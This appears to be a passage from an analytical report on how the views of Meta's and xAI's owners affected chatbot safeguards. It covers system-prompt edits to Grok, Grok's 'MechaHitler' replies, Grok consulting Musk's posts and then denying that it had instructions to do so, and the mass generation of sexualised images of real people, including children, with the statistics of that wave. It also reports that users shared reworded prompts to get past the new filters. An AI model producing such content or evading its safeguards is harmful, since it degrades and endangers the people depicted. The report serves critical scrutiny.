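Biedscheid rejected the idea that misuse of the chatbots was a surprise. He noted that Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers got around its age checks, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use the chatbots as instructed. He found it "reasonably expected" that some users would act maliciously or mischievously. By that standard, a company must design its safeguards for users who test them, including the persistent users whom Meta had dismissed as hypothetical.

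The order's practical effect is uncertain. According to Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, it covers only New Mexico, sets no deadline for the new safeguards, and faces an appeal. The order lasts five years, but that period will pause during the appeal if Meta posts a bond.

The trial did not decide whether Zuckerberg was personally responsible for the chatbot rules. A judge had dropped him from the case at his request in May 2024 (Montoya Bryan, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg’s request to be dropped from a lawsuit*), more than a year before the state obtained the messages about "Mark decision".

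## Elon Musk's complaints about Grok and xAI's safety staff

Elon Musk criticises Grok in public posts on X, and xAI publishes the chatbot's system prompts, so anyone can compare the date of a complaint with the date of a change to the prompts. This was impossible in Meta's case because Mark Zuckerberg complained about cautious chatbots in private, and outsiders learned of his views only from his colleagues' messages and recollections.

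Musk founded xAI in 2023 and promised a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, unlike rivals he considered "woke". Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that people on X often ask Grok to settle arguments, so its political answers have a large audience. In 2025, Musk complained mostly about the slant of those answers rather than refusals. These complaints still matter for safeguards, because a model instructed to be "politically incorrect" may say things it would otherwise decline to say.

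### Complaints and edits in 2025

The year's first controversial edit apparently did not follow a complaint from Musk. In February, as described earlier, an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, said the employee had expected the change to help, had asked nobody to confirm it and, having come from OpenAI, had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out.

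At about the same time, users had shared screenshots of Grok saying that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin publicly called this a "really terrible and bad failure". The employee may therefore have been trying to spare the company another embarrassment, perhaps in response to Babuschkin's criticism, rather than guessing what Musk wanted.

In May another employee, again without approval, added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about a campaign to exterminate white people. Grok repeated the claim in public until xAI disabled the passage. These two incidents suggest a single employee could change what Grok told everyone. With so little review, an owner's opinions could reach the model through any employee who shared them, even if the owner never asked.

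The link to Musk is much clearer from June onwards. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a user objecting to Grok's statement that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly". Several studies support that statement, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July, xAI had instructed Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI had also instructed it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Grok then told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation.

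| Date in 2025 | Musk's complaint | Edit to the system prompt | Change in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | None reported | Ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | Grok briefly leaves out those sources |
| May | None reported | Passage on "white genocide" in South Africa | Grok repeats the claim in public |
| June to 6 July | Grok is "parroting legacy media" | Give "politically incorrect" answers | Asked whether left or right has been more violent since 2016, Grok gave no answer in May but now names the left |
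| 11 July | Grok is too "woke" (a July post) | Act more independently and do not "blindly trust" mainstream media | Grok called the number of genders "potentially infinite" on 8 July but now says there are two |

A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". According to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), the answer changed to "low fertility rates", one of Musk's concerns.

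When the owner publicly promises to fix an answer by morning, he is practically ordering the engineers to change it. The sequence is therefore good evidence that Musk could get answers changed, but little evidence of whether his general contempt for "woke" AI would have affected them without such a promise. The February edit is more likely to be a case of an employee acting on a guess about what Musk wanted, although Babuschkin's explanation makes even that doubtful.

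### The antisemitic replies of July 2025

On 8 July, two days after the "politically incorrect" instruction took effect, Grok praised Adolf Hitler as an effective leader, called itself "MechaHitler" and made remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction. The next day Musk announced a new model, Grok 4.

xAI and its former engineer Devin Kim disagree about the cause. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), a lawsuit that the law firm filed for Kim, says the company blamed bad code. Kim's lawyers instead blame clumsy instructions meant to overcome a possible bias in the Grok 4 models. They say that he had warned xAI about Grok treating racial groups differently, and that Musk wanted the models to reject anything he saw as "woke".

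Both explanations could be partly right, since faulty code can give a model the wrong instructions. The timing suggests the instructions were the cause, but the phrase "politically incorrect" alone was probably not enough. xAI restored a prompt allowing such answers on 15 July, and The Decoder's chronology includes no second episode of Grok praising Hitler. Something else in the prompt, the code or users' requests must have contributed, unless xAI had added other protections in the meantime.

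Nothing suggests that Musk wanted Grok to praise Hitler. But an owner's broad complaint is riskier when staff turn it into a line of a system prompt than when they apply it themselves to individual cases. A model has to interpret the vague instruction across millions of conversations, and "politically incorrect" covers everything from an unfashionable opinion about taxes to hatred of Jews. A human reviewer with the same instruction would probably have recognised that it had limits.

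xAI's decision to bring the permission back within about a week suggests that it regarded the outbreak as a mistake in carrying out the policy, and not as a reason to abandon it.

### Testing the edits

The New York Times tested the edits more systematically. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions under the system prompts that xAI had used over time.

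By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on the government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes these results, and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* describes the same split.

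The count alone is fairly weak evidence of an overall shift to the right. Suppose 21 of the 41 answers moved right, the smallest possible majority, and 14, roughly a third, moved left. If each of those 35 answers had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about three times in ten. The individual examples are more persuasive, because Musk named the answer he disliked and it then changed in the direction he wanted. But newspapers tend to choose striking examples, and the third of answers that moved left suggests he could not simply dictate Grok's politics.

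xAI also sold businesses a version called Unprompted Grok, which lacked the public version's editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This is the strongest evidence that the slant came mainly from the prompt. If xAI had put it into the model during training, the unprompted version should have shown it too.

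By replaying old prompts, the test could measure the effect of xAI's prompt changes but not of the move to Grok 4. Measuring that would require running the same prompt on the old and new models. Political questionnaires are also crude. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used them to compare chatbots but called them imperfect measures that oversimplify complex and often nuanced views.

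Musk's defenders could reasonably describe the edits as corrections. xAI says that Grok is committed to "political neutrality", and Musk has shared research suggesting that Grok is closer to the political centre than its rivals. If every leading chatbot leans left, the unprompted version's resemblance to ChatGPT and Gemini does not prove that it was neutral. Kim also believed that Grok was biased, but he wanted xAI to correct its training. Adding a line to the prompt is faster and cheaper than retraining, but it can also affect answers that nobody had complained about, as it did in July.

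### Grok 4 and Musk's own posts

Musk's statements could also reach users through Grok 4's answers. TechCrunch's *Grok 4 seems to consult Elon Musk to answer controversial questions* reported in July 2025 that the model appeared to look up his posts on X when people asked about Israel and the Palestinians, abortion or immigration law. It also used news articles about his opinions. TechCrunch reproduced this behaviour several times.

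In a report carried by SpaceDaily, the news agency AFP found that Grok looked up Elon Musk's posts for some questions, but did not refer to him in most of the agency's tests. When a user asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, Grok read Musk's posts before replying. For a question about New York's mayoral election, it checked the polls first and then searched for Musk's posts. It found that his latest ones did not mention the race, and noted that a proposal by the Democratic candidate, Zohran Mamdani, "could conflict with Elon's vision".

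Grok denied having instructions to consult Musk. That may have been literally true, because the behaviour xAI acknowledged in the statement quoted earlier could arise without an explicit instruction. But models are often unreliable about their own instructions, so the denial is weak evidence that Grok had none.

Employees still had to give Grok 4 its search tool and decide how to train it, but after that a new post from Musk could change an answer within minutes without anyone editing the prompt. Researchers could have tested this by asking the same question repeatedly on a day when Musk first commented on a subject. If the answer changed just after his post and Grok's search record included that post, that would be strong evidence that the post influenced the answer.

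The effect on strictness is more speculative. TechCrunch and AFP asked Grok for political opinions, and neither tested whether it became more likely to comply with forbidden requests after Musk mocked a safeguard. A request for bomb-making instructions doesn't ask for an opinion, so Grok would probably be less likely to look up Musk's views before responding.

### Grok's strictness compared with its rivals'

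Grok was known for lax safeguards before the July edits. Nolan said in February 2025 that it had fewer guardrails than some competitors, and xAI offered an "Unhinged Mode" and said its replies were "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive". In January 2026, Gold wrote in CNN's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* that Grok was an outlier among mainstream models because it allowed, and sometimes promoted, sexually explicit content.

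These descriptions do not show how often each model refuses requests. A proper comparison would require sending the same requests to Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with the same settings and on the same dates. The answer rates of 5% to 7% in xAI's model card do not allow this comparison because the test requests are private.

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports a far higher estimate for images. A person who worked on Grok's image generator said that requests to "undress" someone had been common since spring 2025 and that Grok granted about 90% of them. This is one anonymous person's recollection of a particular kind of request, so it does not contradict the model card. It does suggest that a product can be very permissive in one area even when the company's general test shows a low answer rate.

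Even an exact comparison would not show that Musk's complaints made Grok less strict, because xAI designed it to be edgy from the start. A change that follows a complaint is better evidence. In the Times's test, Grok refused in May to say which political side had been more violent, but it answered after the July edit. The change involved a single refusal, on a question that was politically sensitive but not dangerous.

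### What staff said about safety at xAI

Most criticism from inside xAI is anonymous. Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, along with people familiar with Musk's thinking, and obtained some internal documents. Gold also relied on unnamed sources. Other former employees spoke to The Verge, and The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* and Futurism's *Safety Last* summarised its reporting. Kim, the main exception, made his accusations under his own name.

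| Claim | Who made it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025 | Two anonymous people | Musk and xAI did not answer the Post |
| Safety staff at X repeatedly warned that its AI tools could make illegal sexual images | Two anonymous people | X did not answer the Post |
| Musk was "really unhappy" about limits on Grok's image and video generator | One anonymous person | xAI's automated email to CNN: "Legacy Media Lies" |
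| Musk saw safety as a form of censorship | One anonymous former employee | Musk said publicly that "everyone's job is safety" |
| Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, called AI safety "useless" | Kim, in his lawsuit and testimony | No immediate comment from xAI or Ba |
| Ba fired Kim for raising safety concerns | Kim, in his lawsuit and testimony | A company witness said under oath that she did not know about the firing |

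The safety team in the first row was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. In October 2026 Kim told New York City Council that three of xAI's 200 technical employees (1.5%) had worked on safety training while he was there. His account and the Post's support each other, provided that he was not one of its sources.

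A safety team of three has so little capacity that overwork is enough to explain its missing a dangerous behaviour, whatever Musk has said about censorship. His attitude may have affected the team's size more than how hard its members tried, since he controlled the budget.

### Sexual content

xAI changed its approach to sexual material. In spring 2025 the company asked its human data team, which reviews and labels material to train Grok, to sign a waiver warning that the job would expose them to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". The Post obtained a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. Soon after Musk returned from his government job, human resources told the team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material.

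Three people said xAI had originally advised staff to skip sexual content so that Grok would not learn to produce it. Two said this had changed by the summer. One person heard that labelling AI-made nude images was acceptable, and another said that the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. xAI also launched Ani, a sexualised companion character. The Post verified source code in which xAI described Ani as "always a little horny" and instructed it to expect the user's "undivided adoration".

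Musk had been urging staff to increase the time people spent talking to Grok, which he tracked with a measure called "user active seconds". Commercial pressure therefore explains these changes at least as well as a dislike of censorship does. The company also directly decided on the waiver, the labelling rules and the companion's prompt, so staff who followed them did not need to infer anything from Musk's jokes or posts.

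Safety teams at X warned management in meetings and messages that the tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. One of Gold's sources said that staff had also raised concerns about inappropriate content with Musk. But X's safety staff had little or no oversight of what Grok posted, and they found it hard to work out which xAI team to contact. X's filters typically found child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, so a newly edited picture would not match.

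Like Meta's child safety staff, the employees in these accounts kept warning their superiors but lacked the authority to stop a product. The accounts offer little support for the idea that executives' contempt for safeguards makes safety staff stop caring. But The Decoder's summary of The Verge's report includes the remark, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." If many employees thought that way, managers would have received fewer warnings even though the staff's private views had not changed.

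Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, told the Post that he often showed her messages asking xAI's engineers to make Grok "more 'based'", a slang term of approval for defying liberal opinion. She spoke under her own name and described direct requests, which would have affected engineers more than public remarks would. But she was in a custody dispute with him, and people had used Grok to make degrading images of her, so she had strong reasons to blame him.

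### Departures before and after January 2026

In November 2025, X reportedly laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety. In early December, three senior people at xAI announced that they were leaving: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour.

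Around the same time, according to one of Gold's sources, Musk met staff from several teams and complained about restrictions on the image and video generator. The source said Musk had been unhappy about "over-censoring" for a long time. Gold doesn't say why the three left, and people usually decide to leave a job some time before they announce it, so Musk's attitude may not have been the reason. When they left, xAI lost much of its senior safety experience, just before users began making large numbers of undressed images of real people.

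Musk may also have had a legitimate complaint about some restrictions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that companies can build filters that check images for children, but that these filters slow the product, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. An executive who objects to those drawbacks may still care about preventing abuse. To judge Musk's objection, outsiders would need to know which restrictions he criticised and how many harmless requests they blocked.

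By February 2026 half of xAI's founders had left. Musk attributed some departures to a restructuring intended to "improve speed of execution". One former employee told The Verge that many people had become disillusioned with the focus on sexual content and the lack of safety standards. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged". Staff also had other reasons to leave. Former employees complained that xAI was always catching up with its rivals, and several used money from its merger with SpaceX to start their own companies.

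Musk defended the lack of a separate safety department by saying everyone at xAI was responsible for safety. He dismissed such departments elsewhere as fakes meant to reassure outsiders, and said Tesla and SpaceX made the safest cars and rockets without a safety team. His criticism has some merit, because a department without authority can achieve very little, as the staff at Meta and X had found. But a company that makes everyone responsible must still decide who runs the tests and who can delay a launch. After the image scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs and tried to recruit more people to its AI safety team, which suggests it saw a need for specialists.

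### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and built systems for training and evaluating Grok. He sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court on 9 June 2026, accusing them of retaliation and wrongful dismissal. By then he was president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, so he had a professional interest in the subject as well as a financial interest in the case.

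According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, Kim chose xAI partly because Musk's public warnings about the dangers of AI led him to believe the company would take those dangers seriously. He also spoke to its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, before accepting the job. This is a rare example of an executive's public concern for safety influencing an employee. If other applicants reasoned the same way, Musk's warnings could have attracted people who were more willing to enforce safeguards and therefore more likely to clash with managers who wanted fewer of them.

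From December 2024 Kim reported to Ba and repeatedly asked for more work on safety. He worried that Grok might help people make bombs or biological weapons, and in July 2025 he proposed testing it more rigorously and training it to refuse dangerous questions. Ba allegedly replied to such concerns that "AI safety is useless" and, another time, that "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim also began a study of Grok's political and racial biases with Hendrycks. Kim's lawyers say he felt he needed a research leader's support because the topic was so sensitive at xAI.

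Ba fired Kim on 15 September 2025, the week Kim planned to present his work to the company's leaders. *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (Bellan, 2026) recounts from the complaint that Ba told him they should "go [their] separate ways" without giving a satisfactory reason. A dismissal like this is much harder for staff to ignore than a post on X. If Kim's account is true, his colleagues had good reason to be careful about raising safety concerns, even if no executive said anything in public.

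The lawsuit blames Ba, not Musk, for the lack of safety work. Kim alleges that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and carry out proper safety tests, and that Ba disregarded his directives. In August 2025, Ba allegedly misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests required in the European Union, until Musk intervened. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) says that Ba led xAI's research and safety efforts, so he was apparently in charge of the safety work that Kim accuses him of opposing. Ba left the company in February 2026.

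This conflicts with the anonymous claim that Musk equated safety with censorship, but both could be accurate. Musk may have wanted tests for weapons and other catastrophic risks while opposing limits on politics and sex. Zuckerberg reportedly made a similar distinction when he supported a ban on explicit chats with younger teenagers but wanted looser rules elsewhere. Staff may have found this distinction hard to follow, and a manager who disliked all safety work could have used Musk's attacks on "woke" AI as an excuse. Kim's lawyers also had a tactical reason to portray Kim as following the owner's instructions and Ba as breaking them.

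xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment on the suit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), and The Star's *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety* (2026) reported that Ba did not either. The company's first public answers under oath came on 16 October 2026, after New York City Council had used a subpoena to make it testify. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of government affairs, said she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations. The lawsuit had been public for four months. The Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters, "I believe she is lying even under oath," according to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*. Menin offered no proof in that account, and a government affairs manager could conceivably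 have known nothing about one engineer's departure. In any case, professing ignorance of the allegations is not the same as denying them.

Menin also told the hearing that she had used Grok to make a sexualised image of herself within seconds, and asked how this was possible if Grok had "strict controls". According to The Riverdale Press' *'Unable to produce answers to basic questions'* (2026), Castillo Madrid replied that the safety team "could look into that specific instance". One attempt doesn't show how often Grok refuses such requests, and Grok might have refused to make a sexualised image of someone other than Menin, who may have consented to hers. But xAI had announced nine months earlier that it had disabled sexualised images of real people, and Grok had no reliable way to verify that the woman in the picture was the user.

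## The wave of undressed images made with Grok

The limits that Menin tested in October 2026 dated from January, when xAI was trying to stop a flood of sexualised pictures of real people. In late December 2025, X users had begun replying to other people's photographs by asking Grok to undress the subject or put her in a bikini. Grok posted the results in the same public thread. On 31 December Elon Musk joined in with a picture of himself in a bikini. The episode is unusually well measured because several groups counted the images, but a new image tool arrived at almost the same time as Musk's joke, so it is hard to tell their effects apart.

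xAI's written rules already banned the worst of these images. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against Musk's companies, quotes an xAI policy from January 2025 against showing people "in a pornographic manner" and against sexualising children. What changed that winter was how easily people could make the pictures, and how their owner seemed to feel about it.

### An easier tool

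*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that faking a sexual picture of someone used to require finding a suitable program, supplying a photograph, generating the picture in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X, one public reply to Grok did all of this. X also offered an "edit image" button for altering the picture in an existing post.

Sources disagree about when everyone got these tools. Baltimore says image generation became free for all users around 7 August 2025, and that the output of sexual images "exploded" after xAI released Grok 4.1 in mid-November. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, dates general access to December, as does OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), which cites a lawsuit by Virginia. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*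 that an editing feature launched in late December.

These accounts may describe different tools, since xAI released several that year. The date matters because a button that appeared a few days before the New Year surge is a much more plausible cause than a tool everyone had been using since August.

### From the first requests to the block

The Quint, an Indian news site, traced an increase in requests to 27 December, when one user asked Grok to reduce the clothing in pictures that several other people had posted. By 30 December, Grok had received hundreds of similar requests.

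Musk shared his bikini picture the next day, along with one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body added, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). He commented "Perfect" on the first picture and answered other users with laughing emojis. TechSpot shows the "Perfect" post with the date 1 January.

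As a leadership signal, the bikini picture was ambiguous. Musk was making fun of himself, and a man who shares a picture of himself in a bikini breaks no rule about consent. But users were already doing the same to women who had not agreed to it, so they could easily have concluded that the owner of X found it funny. It was not his first signal of this kind either. In February 2025 he had invited users to post their "best unhinged NSFW Grok post", according to Notice & Comment, a law journal's blog. (NSFW, "not safe for work", usually means sexual.)

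Requests peaked on 2 January. Over ten minutes around midday in New York, Reuters counted 102 attempts to have Grok edit pictures, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X*. On 6 January Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced the highest engagement in the company's history but did not mention the images. Musk also praised the growth in users.

X limited image creation through Grok's public account to paying users on 8 January (9 January in some reports). On 14 January it announced a wider block on editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then, Malaysia and Indonesia had announced temporary bans on Grok, and several other governments were investigating.

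### Fourteen times as many images

Conger and colleagues used data from an analytics company to count the images Grok posted publicly. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, it posted more than 4.4 million, 14 times as many.

This count covers every kind of image, including harmless ones, so it does not show how fast sexual images increased. If their share of the total stayed the same, they also increased 14-fold. If their share doubled, they increased 28-fold. Nobody has published a separate estimate of the share for the nine days before Musk's posts.

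The ratio cannot isolate the effect of Musk's posts either. If the number of images had grown by 34% every day from 22 December to 8 January, the second nine days would still have had 14 times as many images as the first, without any jump on 31 December.

The real growth was more abrupt than that. Steady growth of 34% would have taken the number to about 1.2 million on 8 January, but Baltimore, citing the Times, says that it reached nearly 600,000 a day. If that was the maximum, a nine-day total of 4.4 million allows only about two slow days, so the number must have climbed to several hundred thousand a day by about 2 January. We would expect a jump at that time if Musk's posts had a large effect, but we might also expect one if people had just discovered a new button and had time to play with it over the holidays.

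The difference between two totals suggests that Grok made roughly 120,000 to 220,000 images on 29 and 30 December, just before Musk joined in. Estimates from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that had earlier counted slurs on Twitter, imply that Grok made about 4.62 million images between 29 December and 8 January. The Times's figure, taken as 4.4 to 4.5 million, leaves out the first two of those days.

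| Period | Implied images per day |
|---|---|
| 22 to 28 December | 13,000 to 27,000 |
| 29 and 30 December | 60,000 to 110,000 |
| 31 December to 8 January | 490,000 to 500,000 |

These figures imply that Grok's daily output had already grown at least twofold, and perhaps eightfold, before Musk's posts, and then grew another four- to eightfold. The calculation is uncertain because the two totals may come from different collections of posts, and a 5% error in either could account for all of the early growth. But it is consistent with The Quint's report that requests were already increasing. Musk's posts may not have caused the later growth either, since output was already rising quickly and could have kept rising without them.

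The growth probably came from users making more requests, not from Grok granting a larger share of them. The anonymous worker told the Washington Post that Grok had granted about 90% of requests to undress someone since spring 2025. If that is right, the share granted could have risen by only about a ninth, to 100%, so nearly all of a 14-fold increase in such images would have to come from more requests.

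### The search for hourly data

Several researchers published rates that might seem to show the wave growing hour by hour. The news site Indicator quotes an estimate for 31 December by the AI detection company Copyleaks and mentions a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh. The last row of the table comes from Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

| Who counted | When | What they counted | Rate per hour |
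|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Non-consensual sexualised images in the stream it watched | About 60 |
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January | Attempts to have Grok edit pictures | About 610 |
| Genevieve Oh | One 24-hour period | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Average, 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images | About 11,400 |

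Differences in how the researchers counted probably explain most of the two tenfold increases across the first three rows. Copyleaks described only the images it happened to see and called its estimate conservative. Reuters counted requests, whether or not Grok granted them. Oh's count may be incomplete too. According to Baltimore, sexual images made up 85% of the output in her analysis, which implies a total of about 190,000 images a day, well under half of the Times's average for early January.

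Accounts of Oh's figure also contradict each other. Indicator gives 6,700 as the total for the day, while other reports give it as an hourly rate. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* dates the count to late December, but a day in early January fits much better. Bloomberg published the figure on 7 January, and a single day with 190,000 images would account for more than half of everything Grok posted in the nine days before 31 December. The date matters because if Oh's 24 hours fell before Musk's posts, the wave would have been nearly at full strength without him.

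The Times published daily counts, so its figure for 31 December combines the hours before and after Musk's posts. Posts on X are timestamped, so someone with the underlying data could count requests by the minute and mark when Musk posted and when each group of users got the new button. If requests were flat that morning and jumped within an hour of his picture, it would be hard to attribute the jump to the button alone.

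It would also be useful to compare requests on X with requests in Grok's separate app, where users make images in private. If Musk's joke worked like the election news in the Pittsburgh experiment, by making people less afraid of disapproval, requests should have increased more on X than in the app. Only xAI could make that comparison, and it would have to allow for the fact that X users could see each other's results. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all of them under someone else's post. Each new picture therefore advertised the tool to everyone reading the thread, whether or not they had heard of Musk's picture.

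### How many of the images were sexual

Three groups estimated the share of Grok's images that were sexual, and each defined it differently.

| | AI Forensics | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Dates of the images | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
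| Share | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The Times used one AI model to find images that contained women and another to decide whether they were sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. The result was that 41% of the sampled images were sexual images of women, which would be 1.8 million of all 4.4 million images. This estimate assumes that 31 December and 8 January, which were not in the sample, resembled the days between them.

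The Center counted an image as sexual if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Its figure of 65% is higher than the Times's partly because it includes men and children. Bouchaud found that 81% of the scantily dressed people in Grok's images appeared to be women. If the same was true of the Center's sample, sexualised women would make up about 53% of all images (0.81 × 65%). The remaining gap of 12 percentage points is presumably due to the Times's more cautious approach.

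All three figures cover more than abuse. They would include a picture of an imaginary woman in a bikini, or one that a woman requested of herself in a swimsuit on a beach. Still, a large part of the total clearly involved people who had not agreed. CIR's *Grok’d* examined 1,625 requests for abusive images on 7 January and found that 72% concerned women, nearly always in a sexual way. For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

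AI Forensics' sample covers eight days, six of them before Musk's posts. Grok made far more images on the last two days, 31 December and 1 January, so most of the sample could come from those days if it reflected the number of images made each day. A breakdown by day would show whether users were already asking mainly for sexual images before Musk posted.

### From 101 images of children to 23,000

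One estimate is that Grok made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center found 101 such images in a random sample of 20,000, a share of 0.505%. Multiplying that share by about 4.62 million images gives 23,338.

A different random sample would have contained a slightly different number. For a rare event, the typical error is roughly the square root of the count, here about 10. A 95% confidence interval extends about two such errors either way, from 81 to 121 images, or 18,800 to 27,900 across the whole period. The estimate for all sexualised images is proportionally much more precise because it is based on 12,995 images in the sample. Its interval is about 2.97 to 3.03 million.

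Mislabelled images are probably a bigger problem than sampling error. The Center's analysis relied partly on AI, and judging a person's age from a picture is difficult. If the software wrongly labelled one in a thousand of the other images as showing sexualised children, and nobody corrected the errors, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes. It could also have missed real cases.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. Bouchaud also used a sample of about 20,000 images, checked those of young people by hand, and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. The same extrapolation would give about 7,000 such images. Bouchaud examined somewhat different days and did not count boys or sexual poses, so the lower figure does not refute the higher one. Both figures imply that Grok made thousands of these images in under two weeks.

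### What happened when X tightened the limits

The number of images fell sharply after 8 January, when X restricted the tool to paying users. The share showing people in minimal attire also fell, from around half to below 10% on 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), an update to Bouchaud's report.

Most of that fall must have happened before the wider block of 14 January could have had much effect. Perhaps xAI had already tightened its filters without announcing it. Paying users may also have asked for different things, since X has their payment details and they have more to lose from a ban. In either case, the fall followed a change to the product. It shows that a joke could not keep the wave going once most users had lost the tool, but Musk's joke may still have had an effect in December.

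Some users tried to get around the new limits. According to Baltimore, people on forums such as Reddit shared wordings that still worked, and journalists found that Grok continued to produce some sexual images in response to more elaborate requests. People without a subscription could also switch to Grok's app or website, which had looser limits than X. AI Forensics found that these still produced full nudity and sexual acts. No one outside xAI knows how many people switched, so the total number of images may have fallen less than the number on X.

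Fortune (2026) reported that Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, said that the more she spoke out, the more people targeted her with such images. Her experience suggests that some users wanted to punish her for objecting, and a stricter filter could easily annoy the same people. But none of these reports gives the number of attempts per user before and after the limits, so it is unclear whether tighter rules made anyone try harder.

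X was slow to remove existing images. Engadget reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January, although X claimed "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. X's own chatbot had made and posted these images, so X did not need to wait for users to report them.

In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that sexualised pictures of celebrities were still available through Grok. One video on X made with Grok's image tool showed St. Clair dancing in a bikini.

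### Three per cent of image conversations in February and March

Fontana and colleagues did the most careful study, which began after the limits were introduced. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images in 50,041.

They used an AI model to find conversations in which a user explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok complied. It flagged 2,643. A human annotator checked them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05%. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Without those cases, the share is 2.94%.

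The Center's 65% and Fontana and colleagues' 3% cannot be used to show how much the problem shrank, because they measure different things. The Center's figure includes bikini pictures of imaginary women and images in which Grok added revealing clothes that nobody had requested, while Fontana and colleagues' figure excludes both. The later study also counted conversations instead of single images, and by then only paying users could request images through Grok's account on X. Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell whether abuse had increased or decreased, because they have no comparable data from before the limits. AI Forensics' figures, which fell from around half to below 10%, are a better comparison because the same group measured minimal attire both times.

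The 3% figure may also be too low. The researchers could not retrieve the pictures from 1,436 conversations. X or the users had presumably deleted some of them, and abusive pictures are the most likely to be deleted. In the extreme case that all the missing pictures were abusive, the rate would be 5.8%.

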